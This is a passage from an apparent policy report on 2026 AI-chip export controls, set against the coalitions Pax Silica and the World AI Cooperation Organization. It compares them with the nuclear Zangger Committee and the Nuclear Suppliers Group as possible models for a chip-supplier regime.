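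The biggest reversal came on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so officials seem to have drawn the line around products already on sale. The seller must meet several conditions:

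- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.
- Chinese orders may not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

This relaxation applies only to exports from the United States. Sales from other countries to China still face a presumption of denial, so an allied government would not reproduce the policy by copying only the list.

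Chinese companies could also use chips without importing them, for example by renting an Nvidia cluster in Malaysia over the internet. BIS issued a rule against this that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s, while some clusters have tens of thousands of chips. Sites that share work as a single system count together towards the limit, and data centres that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

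The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Buyers with American headquarters can be exempt. BIS also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. This makes sense for enforcement, but in the same year BIS made it easier for Chinese companies to buy an H200 and harder for them to rent one. A partner government that wants to match American policy has to keep checking whether it has changed.

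### Why chip controls moved outside Wassenaar

Supplier states already had a forum for agreeing on common controls, the Vienna-based Wassenaar Arrangement. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses. It replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee through which 17 states kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* dates the agreement to create it to December 1995. Its founders wanted Russia to join, partly to remove obstacles to Russian trade in high technology.

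The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted its founding document in July 1996 and now number 42, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, as well as Russia, but not China or Taiwan. The members agree on control lists by consensus, then apply them through national law. As the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI explains, the lists are politically but not legally binding.

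The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so every member has a veto. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many of the states seeking new controls have wanted them partly to keep technology from Russia, which is a member and can block them. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* points out that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and that expelling Russia would require Russia's agreement. Russia has also obstructed the admission of new members, including Montenegro, as The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) reported. Even when no member uses its veto, adding a new technology to the control list can take up to three years.

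Wassenaar still works on less contentious items. At the December 2025 meeting, its members reported updates on lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment. They did not mention AI chips in their summary.

The suppliers responded by putting similar items on their national lists. France, Britain, Canada, Italy and Spain did this during 2024 for technologies such as quantum computers and semiconductors. In September of that year the United States began to let exporters send 24 kinds of technology without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia qualified at first, though not for every item. Within two days the Netherlands and Japan had also expanded their chip-related controls. CSIS calls the licensing system a de facto multilateral regime. This overstates how multilateral it is, since one government decides which countries'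 controls are equivalent, but states do have an incentive to adopt the controls because they get easier trade with the United States. South Korea, a main source of advanced memory, was not among the first eleven countries to qualify.

Goods move freely within the EU's market, so a company could send a machine from a member state that controls its export to one that does not, and export it from there. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes one partial remedy, which lets a member state require a licence for an item because it is on another member's national list.

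A common EU list would be simpler, but the European Commission could change it only to reflect commitments that member states had accepted in treaties or in bodies such as Wassenaar. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar had not adopted them. The Commission then added the items through its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, this was the first update to include controls that the regimes had not agreed.

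A year later the Commission added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, again partly because of such commitments, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported. The EU's Official Journal published the new list on 19 November 2026, the day the American remote-access rule took effect.

Wassenaar could no longer produce the controls that most of its members wanted, but as the EU's manoeuvre shows, those members still found its name useful as a legal basis. A UN text on chips might be useful to suppliers in the same way, even if the UN could not enforce it.

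### The dispute over equipment

The suppliers agree more about controlling the most advanced machines than about the older ones that China still buys. Members of the US Congress from both parties want to close that gap with the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act). *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would give allies with large chip industries 150 days to align their controls on China with Washington's. If they did not, the United States would itself restrict their equipment makers. In late November 2026 Congress was negotiating whether to attach the bill to its annual defence legislation.

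The bill covers immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). Support may matter as much as sales because these machines need spare parts and regular work by the maker's engineers. A ban on servicing would gradually reduce what Chinese factories can do with equipment they already own.

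Supporters of joint controls have a reasonable case. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep China from getting equipment critical to its military ambitions. If an American company stops selling a tool and a Japanese company offers a substitute, the American company loses the sale and China keeps the capability. Because of this problem, US regulations already have officials review some equipment applications case by case when an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job. The MATCH Act would deal with the foreign product instead.

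The Dutch government objects mainly to the method. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the US MATCH Act goes "way too far" and would put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said. If Congress passes the bill, he will ask the US administration not to enforce it. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) summarises the objections as sovereignty and economic risk.

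IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, complained in 2024 that ideology was driving the debate over chip controls more than facts were. ASML is hardly neutral with that much revenue at stake, but the revenue also pays for research on the next generation of machines. If ASML's lead shrank, the Netherlands would lose income and the supplier states would lose some of the power they want to use.

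The Netherlands still joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition, in June 2026. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the disagreement over the bill remained. The Dutch seem willing to control exports alongside the United States as long as they issue the licences themselves. They would probably lose that willingness if a chip-supplier group made decisions by deadlines the United States set, while a group that needed consensus could have Wassenaar's problem on a smaller scale.

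### Do the controls work?

The best-known figures on smuggling are no longer recent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers don't declare the chips to customs, so researchers have to work from press reports, court cases and resellers' offers. Across that range, smuggling could be anything from a nuisance to a major source of China's computing power.

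The range of Chinese production is easier to estimate but still uncertain. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was assessing his own policy area, and Chinese output has had well over a year to grow since. A chip count also doesn't measure differences in speed, memory and the software that links chips into clusters.

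In the Panel's figures, the United States has about five times as much known computing power as China. This lead could be due to the controls, to American companies' much higher spending on data centres, or to both, and the figures aren't enough to tell which.

Chinese companies' behaviour is better evidence that the controls constrain them. They would have less reason to pay smugglers or rent computers in Malaysia if they could buy enough good chips at home. The equipment controls probably contribute to the shortage, because a factory without extreme-ultraviolet machines needs more steps to make comparable chips and loses more of them to defects.

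One argument against the controls is that China has made progress despite them, as its share of notable AI models is much larger than its share of known computing power. The controls also deprive foreign suppliers of revenue and give Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic chipmakers they might otherwise ignore. The argument about domestic chipmakers is strongest over the long term, because a new chip industry takes years to build. Controls can work for some time and still help create the competitor that eventually makes them ineffective.

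American policy may now affect the gap more than smuggling does. Under the January 2026 conditions, a company that had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers could send up to 200,000 to China with licences, more than the think tank's median estimate for a whole year of smuggling. The controls have most likely slowed China's access to computing power without coming close to stopping its AI development. The public figures are not enough to determine how much they have slowed that access.

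### What suppliers cannot check after a sale

A licence depends on promises about the future. The seller knows who signed the contract, but often not where a chip will be in two years or what it will be doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies three abilities that export controls assume and do not themselves provide:

- verifying the use and the user after the sale
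- detecting diversion through third countries
- preventing restricted buyers from getting equivalent computing through the cloud or by combining weaker chips

The new rules deal with these gaps mostly through paperwork. A laboratory test confirms an H200's speed before it leaves the United States, and the buyer commits to screening procedures that cover what happens afterwards. The remote-access rule applies when an exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so a customer that hides its parent company may avoid it. A customer could also rent a moderate amount of computing power from each of several unconnected providers. Ansari raises the same weakness in identity checks by cloud companies, which cannot easily see what their competitors have sold to the same person.

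Technical checks might help, since cloud providers already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. Classifiers have used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where operators were not trying to hide anything. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

A more direct method is to build a meter into the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but engineers designed them for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a secure version, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. For now, suppliers cannot reliably tell whether a buyer is meeting a safety condition in a licence, and an endorsement from the Dialogue would not change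 that.

### The four questions

No one outside the supplier states authorised the controls. BIS acts under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the other governments act under their own laws or EU law. The Wassenaar Arrangement provides shared control lists and, for the EU, a legal basis. Unlike the supplier groups for nuclear and chemical goods, it is not backed by a universal treaty.

Each government writes its own control list, but the United States usually moves first and the others decide how far to follow. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its rules without consulting the public first, as it did for the H200. According to its announcement, BIS wrote the remote-access rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

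Non-members have few ways to be heard. Wassenaar gives them a technical briefing on changes its members have already made. Anyone may send BIS comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. Indonesia and Brazil, both now subject to new licence requirements, could use their comments to ask for an amendment, and their diplomats can make the same request in Washington, but neither country has a vote.

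No universal body oversees the controls, so there is no agreed procedure for handling a disagreement with one. In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the WTO, the nearest available forum. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security questions, and tightened the controls the following year.

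## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

A licence can keep chips from a buyer, but it gives other countries no reason to side with the supplier. During 2026 the United States and China each recruited partners into its own coalition outside the UN. The American coalition, Pax Silica, is based on joint declarations about the AI supply chain. The Chinese one, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is a treaty body with headquarters in Shanghai. By August, Pax Silica had 25 signatories and the Chinese organisation had 29 founding members. Roughly 140 of the UN's 193 members had joined neither in their own name, and the UN Dialogue was the only one of the three forums where they had a seat.

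### The declaration of December 2025

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025. It covers what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

Sources disagree about Pax Silica's original members. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine, including the Netherlands, which did not sign until the following June. The higher counts probably include governments that attended as guests or signed soon afterwards.

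The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page long and commits its signatories to nothing definite. They "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "seek". They come closest to export controls when they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each government with its own rules. They make only a soft promise to supply one another, saying they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They do not promise to withhold anything from anyone else, and they do not mention the UN.

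The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* has a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for the United States to lead "a new era of international economic diplomacy". A copy on the Lithuanian government's website omits it. Other governments would presumably find the shorter version easier to sign.

### Growth and the June summit

By the second summit, in June 2026, Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had joined, judging by the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Tanner and colleagues record ten more signatories that week: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU. That brought the total to 24, and ITIF counts 25 by August.

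The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a way to strengthen chip supply and create business for European firms. France had opposed it. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Euronews report that France saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", and that the Commission called the declaration a political statement with no legal force. Tao writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in emphasizing the disagreement, but the Commission is plainly right that the declaration is political and not legally binding.

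At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a second text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Signing the statement does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, and at least ten of the 35 had not signed the Pax Silica Declaration by August, when it had only 25 signatories. But Washington was preparing to hold all 35 to much the same standard.

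Members can expect some practical benefits. The Atlantic Council mentions "concierge" services for governments that want to buy American AI products. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of that money Congress had provided or the department had spent.

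The State Department offered up to $50 million for one project that would directly affect chip control, a cargo-checking system starting with Panama's ports and customs authorities. The system would compare shipping records with customs declarations, verify shipments cryptographically and speed up the ones that pass. If it works, smugglers will find it harder to send chips through a third country under a false description. It would not help after the chips arrive, when suppliers most need to know who is using them.

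Taiwan could not sign alongside the other participants because Beijing objects to anything that treats the island as a state. It attended the December launch as a guest, and in June it endorsed the Pax Silica principles through a separate joint statement. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* still counts Taiwan as part of the group. This arrangement lets the coalition work with the main producer of advanced chips without settling whether Taiwan is a state.

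### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026, at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The State Department said the declaration turned shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline".

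The baseline consists of two definitions. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or transfer to hostile actors could give those actors a large military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or endanger national security. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. A government could fit almost anything in the AI supply chain under one of these definitions.

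The signatories also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in major economic sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of the technology itself

The last of these is the most likely place for governments to negotiate a common list of controlled goods, but they have not done so yet. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no shared control list or binding system of limits on exports to China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) likewise finds no trade bans or treaty obligations in it.

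Britain's was the only European government among the ten. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three days before the ceremony that EU countries objected to vague definitions and saw a risk to their freedom to regulate. Freitas de Sousa (2026), in *União Europeia com reservas em relação à Pax Silica*, names the French and Dutch governments among the critics. Their worry had a recent precedent in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put some EU members in a less trusted tier than others, although goods move freely between them. If Washington could decide what counts as "sensitive", it might cite a text the Europeans had already signed to ask for new restrictions.

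The two sides also disagreed about what to call the technology. The Trump administration wanted "Super Intelligence", while the EU's AI Act regulates "artificial intelligence". Using a different term in an international text might have caused legal confusion, so the negotiators added a footnote saying that for some participants the two terms mean the same thing.

On 11 November EU member states authorised the Commission to negotiate, but they did not finish their internal coordination in time for it to sign on the 15th. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign the following week. On 25 November Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted only the United States and nine others.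 By the end of the month the EU was dealing with the American bill on chipmaking equipment. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, insisted that Europe's own controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

### Is Pax Silica a chip-supplier group?

A chip-supplier group needs members that control a scarce input, and the members have to coordinate who may buy it. Pax Silica does well on the first count:

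| Scarce input | Main source | Pax Silica Declaration | Among the ten in San Francisco? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | United States | December 2025 | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | December 2025 | Yes |
| Light-sensitive coatings, other factory equipment | Japan, United States | December 2025 | Yes |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands | June 2026 | No |
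| Leading-edge chip production | Taiwan | Separate statement | No |

With the Netherlands and Taiwan attached, the coalition includes a main source of every input in the table. But ASML and TSMC, two of the three dominant companies the UN Panel named, are based in places that were not among the ten in San Francisco. The group of governments that agreed on common definitions in November therefore did not include the homes of two of the strongest bottlenecks.

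Most of the other members contribute something different. The Atlantic Council says members were chosen for their capabilities: Australia has minerals, the UAE and Qatar have energy and money to invest, India has engineers, and Singapore is a hub for networks and American technology firms. Several of these countries also want to buy more chips. The UAE, India and Singapore complained about their place in the second tier of the Diffusion Rule.

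A group struggles to withhold a product that many of its members are trying to buy. An oil cartel that admitted its largest customers would find it just as hard to agree to cut sales. But customers inside the group can object before a restriction takes effect. Indonesia and Brazil had no such chance when the United States extended its licensing rules to them.

Membership does not protect a country from those rules either. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and signed in San Francisco on 15 November. Four days later the American remote-access rule took effect, and it requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore. The State Department runs Pax Silica, but the Commerce Department issues export licences, and the declarations do not oblige it to reward Pax Silica partners.

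*The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose between it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as pushing members towards joint projects and coordinated export controls. The San Francisco definitions would be a sensible first step, since governments can hardly coordinate controls before they agree on what to protect. But a member that sold a lithography machine to China would breach none of the declarations. Its own law might forbid the sale, as Dutch law does for the most advanced machines, but that was already true before Pax Silica.

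For now, Pax Silica includes the chip suppliers but is not a chip-supplier group. Bean reports the usual criticisms, that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and missing Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. That seems fair as a judgement of its potential. If the suppliers wanted to form a tighter group, they could do so within one of the five working groups without founding a new body.

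### The Shanghai organisation

China's coalition is much more formally organized. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping took up the proposal at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the next Shanghai conference opened.

The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Asian founders include Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos. Apart from China, none of the known founders is a main source of the inputs that limit the supply of advanced AI chips.

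The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. "Independent" means that the organisation is not part of the UN and does not take instructions from it. The reference to the Charter only weakly suggests alignment with the UN, because the Charter's purposes, such as peace and international cooperation, are so broad that nearly any organisation could subscribe to them. NATO's founding treaty also invokes the Charter's purposes and principles, but NATO is not an implementing arm of the General Assembly.

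UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, ten days after opening the Dialogue in Geneva. His presence gave China useful publicity and suggests that he did not see the new body as a threat. It did not give the body a UN mandate, which only member states could grant.

The World AI Cooperation Organization could fairly easily become an observer at the UN General Assembly once it is running. The Assembly grants observer status to intergovernmental organisations whose work concerns it, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body that China helped to found, has had that status since 2004. Pax Silica could not apply, because it has no legal existence apart from the governments that signed its declarations.

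China argues for the organisation first on behalf of countries that lack AI of their own. The Next Web reports that at the Dialogue in Geneva, China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI, while the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China's argument suited the audience, since governments had ranked capacity-building first in consultations before the meeting. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that AI is leaving behind.

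The other part of the case is an attack on the American coalition. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the San Francisco signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance for all of humanity. China's foreign ministry made the same complaint the day after the signing. The complaint is reasonable when made about a supplier group, but it could also be made about the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 members, about 15% of the UN's membership, and will also work outside the UN.

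The obvious criticism is that the organisation promises its members very little. China's account of the agreement lists its aims as promoting cooperation and governance and keeping AI development healthy, safe and fair, but does not mention a budget, binding safety rules or a guaranteed share of computing power. More concrete offers may come, since China's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation at the conference that followed, with computing among its eight areas. But China is itself trying to get more advanced chips and has few to spare. A ministry in Laos can download an open Chinese model for free, but it still needs processors to run it for a whole country.

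Cheap, efficient models are still valuable because they reduce how many processors a country needs. If Chinese developers keep narrowing the gap with fewer chips, access to their models could matter more to a poor country than a place in an American supply chain. That would weaken the chip suppliers' influence, which depends on how much a buyer loses without their chips.

### Kazakhstan and the American letter

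Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and Helberg celebrated it as the first member from Central Asia. Three weeks later the country's deputy prime minister and minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Shanghai agreement. In mid-August Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both organizations.

Kazakhstan probably wants to avoid offending Russia and China, the two powerful neighbours it lies between, while attracting American investment to develop its large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips. Its government also sits on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the head of the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch that July. The Pax Silica Declaration forbids none of this, and joining several bodies is a sensible form of forum shopping for a country in Kazakhstan's position.

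The United States saw it differently. On 14 August, as Stanciuc recounts, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The draft, which does not name China, tells partners that they cannot combine the Pax Silica Declaration with a rival framework. It says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes signing the declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

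The draft letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change first. The State Department declined to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents. Even as a draft, the letter shows how American officials wanted to use the coalition. The declaration does not prohibit double membership, so the letter would have added that rule. At least ten of the recipients had never signed the declaration.

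Such an ultimatum could work on a government that values American chips more than Chinese support, but it would be riskier with Kazakhstan. Stanciuc points out that China used its near-monopolies on certain minerals to retaliate during the tariff war, and one purpose of Pax Silica is to find other sources. Expelling a country with large reserves would defeat that purpose. Washington may therefore have to tolerate double membership from partners that hold scarce minerals while discouraging it in those that mainly want to buy.

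A demand for exclusivity would also make it harder to link the group to the UN, because the Dialogue is open to every government, including China's. If American officials treated cooperation with a Chinese-led body as disloyal, partners would have to wonder whether those officials would see a joint proposal with China in Geneva or New York the same way.

### How the members behave at the UN

So far, the other members of Pax Silica have not followed the United States in its dispute with the UN. Of the 23 states that had signed the Pax Silica Declaration by the end of June, only the United States voted against the Panel in the General Assembly in February 2026. The other 22 voted for it or did not vote, and none abstained. The vote shows that Washington would find little support among its partners for a common front against the Panel, though it did not test the coalition's discipline, because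 many of the 22 had not yet joined Pax Silica.

Some of these governments also help run the Dialogue. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Geneva meeting less than two weeks after her country joined Pax Silica, and South Korea's ambassador will co-chair the next one. They evidently see no conflict between securing a supply chain with the United States and discussing AI with everyone at the UN.

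A conflict could still develop over regulation. One of the San Francisco working groups is meant to cover innovation-friendly policy, and the Dialogue's topics include the compatibility of different approaches to governance. The Atlantic Council would like Pax Silica to become a de facto "global AI regulatory zone" with common standards. Those standards would compete with any rules that came out of the Dialogue.

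### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments also deal with each other directly. In July 2026 they were preparing for their first official AI talks under President Trump, The Next Web reported. These talks are separate from both coalitions and do not include other UN members.

The American decision of January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China could affect chip supply more than any declaration. It came barely a month after the launch of Pax Silica, and American law did not require any partner's consent. Japan or the Netherlands might give up sales to China at Washington's request, and Washington might then trade the restriction away for something it wanted more. The Pax Silica texts do not protect them against that. A real supplier group would need a rule that no member relaxes a shared export control without consulting the others, and the United States would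 have the most to lose from it.

### The four questions

Neither coalition has a mandate from the UN. The US State Department launched Pax Silica, and each government joined on its own authority. The founders of the Shanghai organisation established it by treaty and promised to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, but this gives the General Assembly no control over it.

Neither group has a joint control list to write. Pax Silica's members keep their national lists, although the San Francisco definitions could guide a common one. The ten governments that negotiated those definitions would then have a head start over members that join later. The Shanghai organisation has no comparable supply to control, so any rules it writes are more likely to concern training, technical standards and shared models.

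Both coalitions invite non-members to their events. Canada and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, were guests at Pax Silica's launch, and more than a dozen affiliated countries took part in the June summit. Representatives of other countries and organisations also watched the signing in Shanghai. Guests can make their case informally, but neither coalition has announced a procedure that would require members to respond.

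The February vote, in which no other Pax Silica signatory voted with the United States, is almost the only evidence of how the group handles disagreement with the UN. If the governments in the 2027 consultations called for guaranteed access to computing power, each Pax Silica member would decide for itself whether to support the text, and the declarations would give Washington no grounds to complain about those that did. Every supplier would be equally free to ignore the text afterwards.

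## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike the members of Pax Silica, states that export nuclear goods have a duty under a treaty that nearly every country has joined, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise to pursue disarmament. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and keep the right to use nuclear technology peacefully. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

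Nuclear exporters formed two groups connected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Zangger Committee interprets one paragraph of the treaty, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has wider rules and is less closely tied to it. They are the clearest precedent for a chip-supplier group that acts as an implementing arm.

### Article III.2 and the Zangger Committee

Article III.2 forbids every party to supply certain goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. Safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The rule covers nuclear material, such as uranium and plutonium, and equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce material that can fuel a bomb.

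The treaty does not list this equipment. A reactor vessel clearly qualifies, but a pump could be used in a reactor or a chemical plant. If each exporter had decided for itself what qualified, the strict ones would have lost sales to the lax ones.

In 1971 fifteen states began meeting in Vienna to agree on a list, some of them before they had joined the treaty. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings. The group wrote one memorandum on materials and another on equipment, which together became the "trigger list", because exporting a listed item triggers the requirement for safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty had to accept three conditions:

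- It would not use the material for nuclear explosives.
- It would accept IAEA safeguards on the material, including any that the imported equipment produced.
- It would not re-export the goods to another state outside the treaty unless that state accepted safeguards too.

Most members then sent identical letters to the head of the IAEA, promising to apply the list through their own export laws. The IAEA circulated the letters to its members on 3 September 1974 as information circular INFCIRC/209. It published the list but did not vote on it.

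In a working paper for the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, the Zangger Committee (2026) describes itself as a technical body that interprets Article III.2. Its 39 members all belong to the treaty, and they still revise the list by consensus. In November 2025, for example, they clarified that heavy water exports need controls only if the water is for a nuclear reactor.

The treaty's parties gave their approval gradually, at the review conferences they hold about every five years. In 1975 they noted the suppliers' requirements without naming the committee. In 1990 one of the conference's main committees named the suppliers' committee and urged all states to adopt its requirements for buyers outside the treaty, but the conference did not agree on a final declaration. The UN Secretariat's *Other Activities Relevant to Article III* (1995) reports that developing countries largely accepted the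 list because they thought it clarified conditions already in the treaty.

### India's test and the second group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Documents collected by the Wilson Center show that the plutonium came from a reactor Canada had supplied, and that the United States had provided the reactor's heavy water. Canada had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed, so the reactor had no international safeguards. India called the test a peaceful explosion.

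The Zangger list was almost ready for publication, but American officials doubted that it would be enough. Stewart (2025), drawing on British archives in *Finally a functional regime*, attributes their doubt to France, a major exporter that had refused to join the treaty and so would not accept rules tied to it. The tie had given the list a legal basis but kept out a supplier that the others needed. Charles Van Doren, a senior US official, told the British that it might have been wiser to write the Zangger rules without it.

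Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, proposed a new group that France could join. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany met in London in 1975, and by 1978 the group had fifteen members. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) concludes that France made the group possible but limited its guidelines to what every member would accept.

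The IAEA published those guidelines in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254. They went beyond the Zangger list by requiring buyers to protect nuclear material from theft and to accept safeguards on plants they built with certain imported know-how. They also asked suppliers to be especially careful with two technologies that can produce material for a bomb: enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

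The United States, Britain and Canada most wanted "full-scope safeguards" on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, but the guidelines left them out. Without them, a country could run an inspected foreign reactor alongside an uninspected one of its own. France refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale, and the US State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977) records that West Germany also resisted.

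The group then held no full meeting until 1991. Stewart shows how this hampered efforts to stop Pakistan's nuclear program, which bought mostly dual-use goods. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices that are common in industry, though certain high-frequency models can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. British officials had to approach other governments one at a time, and by 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges.

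In 1981 Britain took a proposal on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee. British officials argued that developing countries would find it harder to call the committee discriminatory, because its authority came from the treaty. But the treaty also limited the committee to listing goods made specially for nuclear use, so the resulting controls were narrow.

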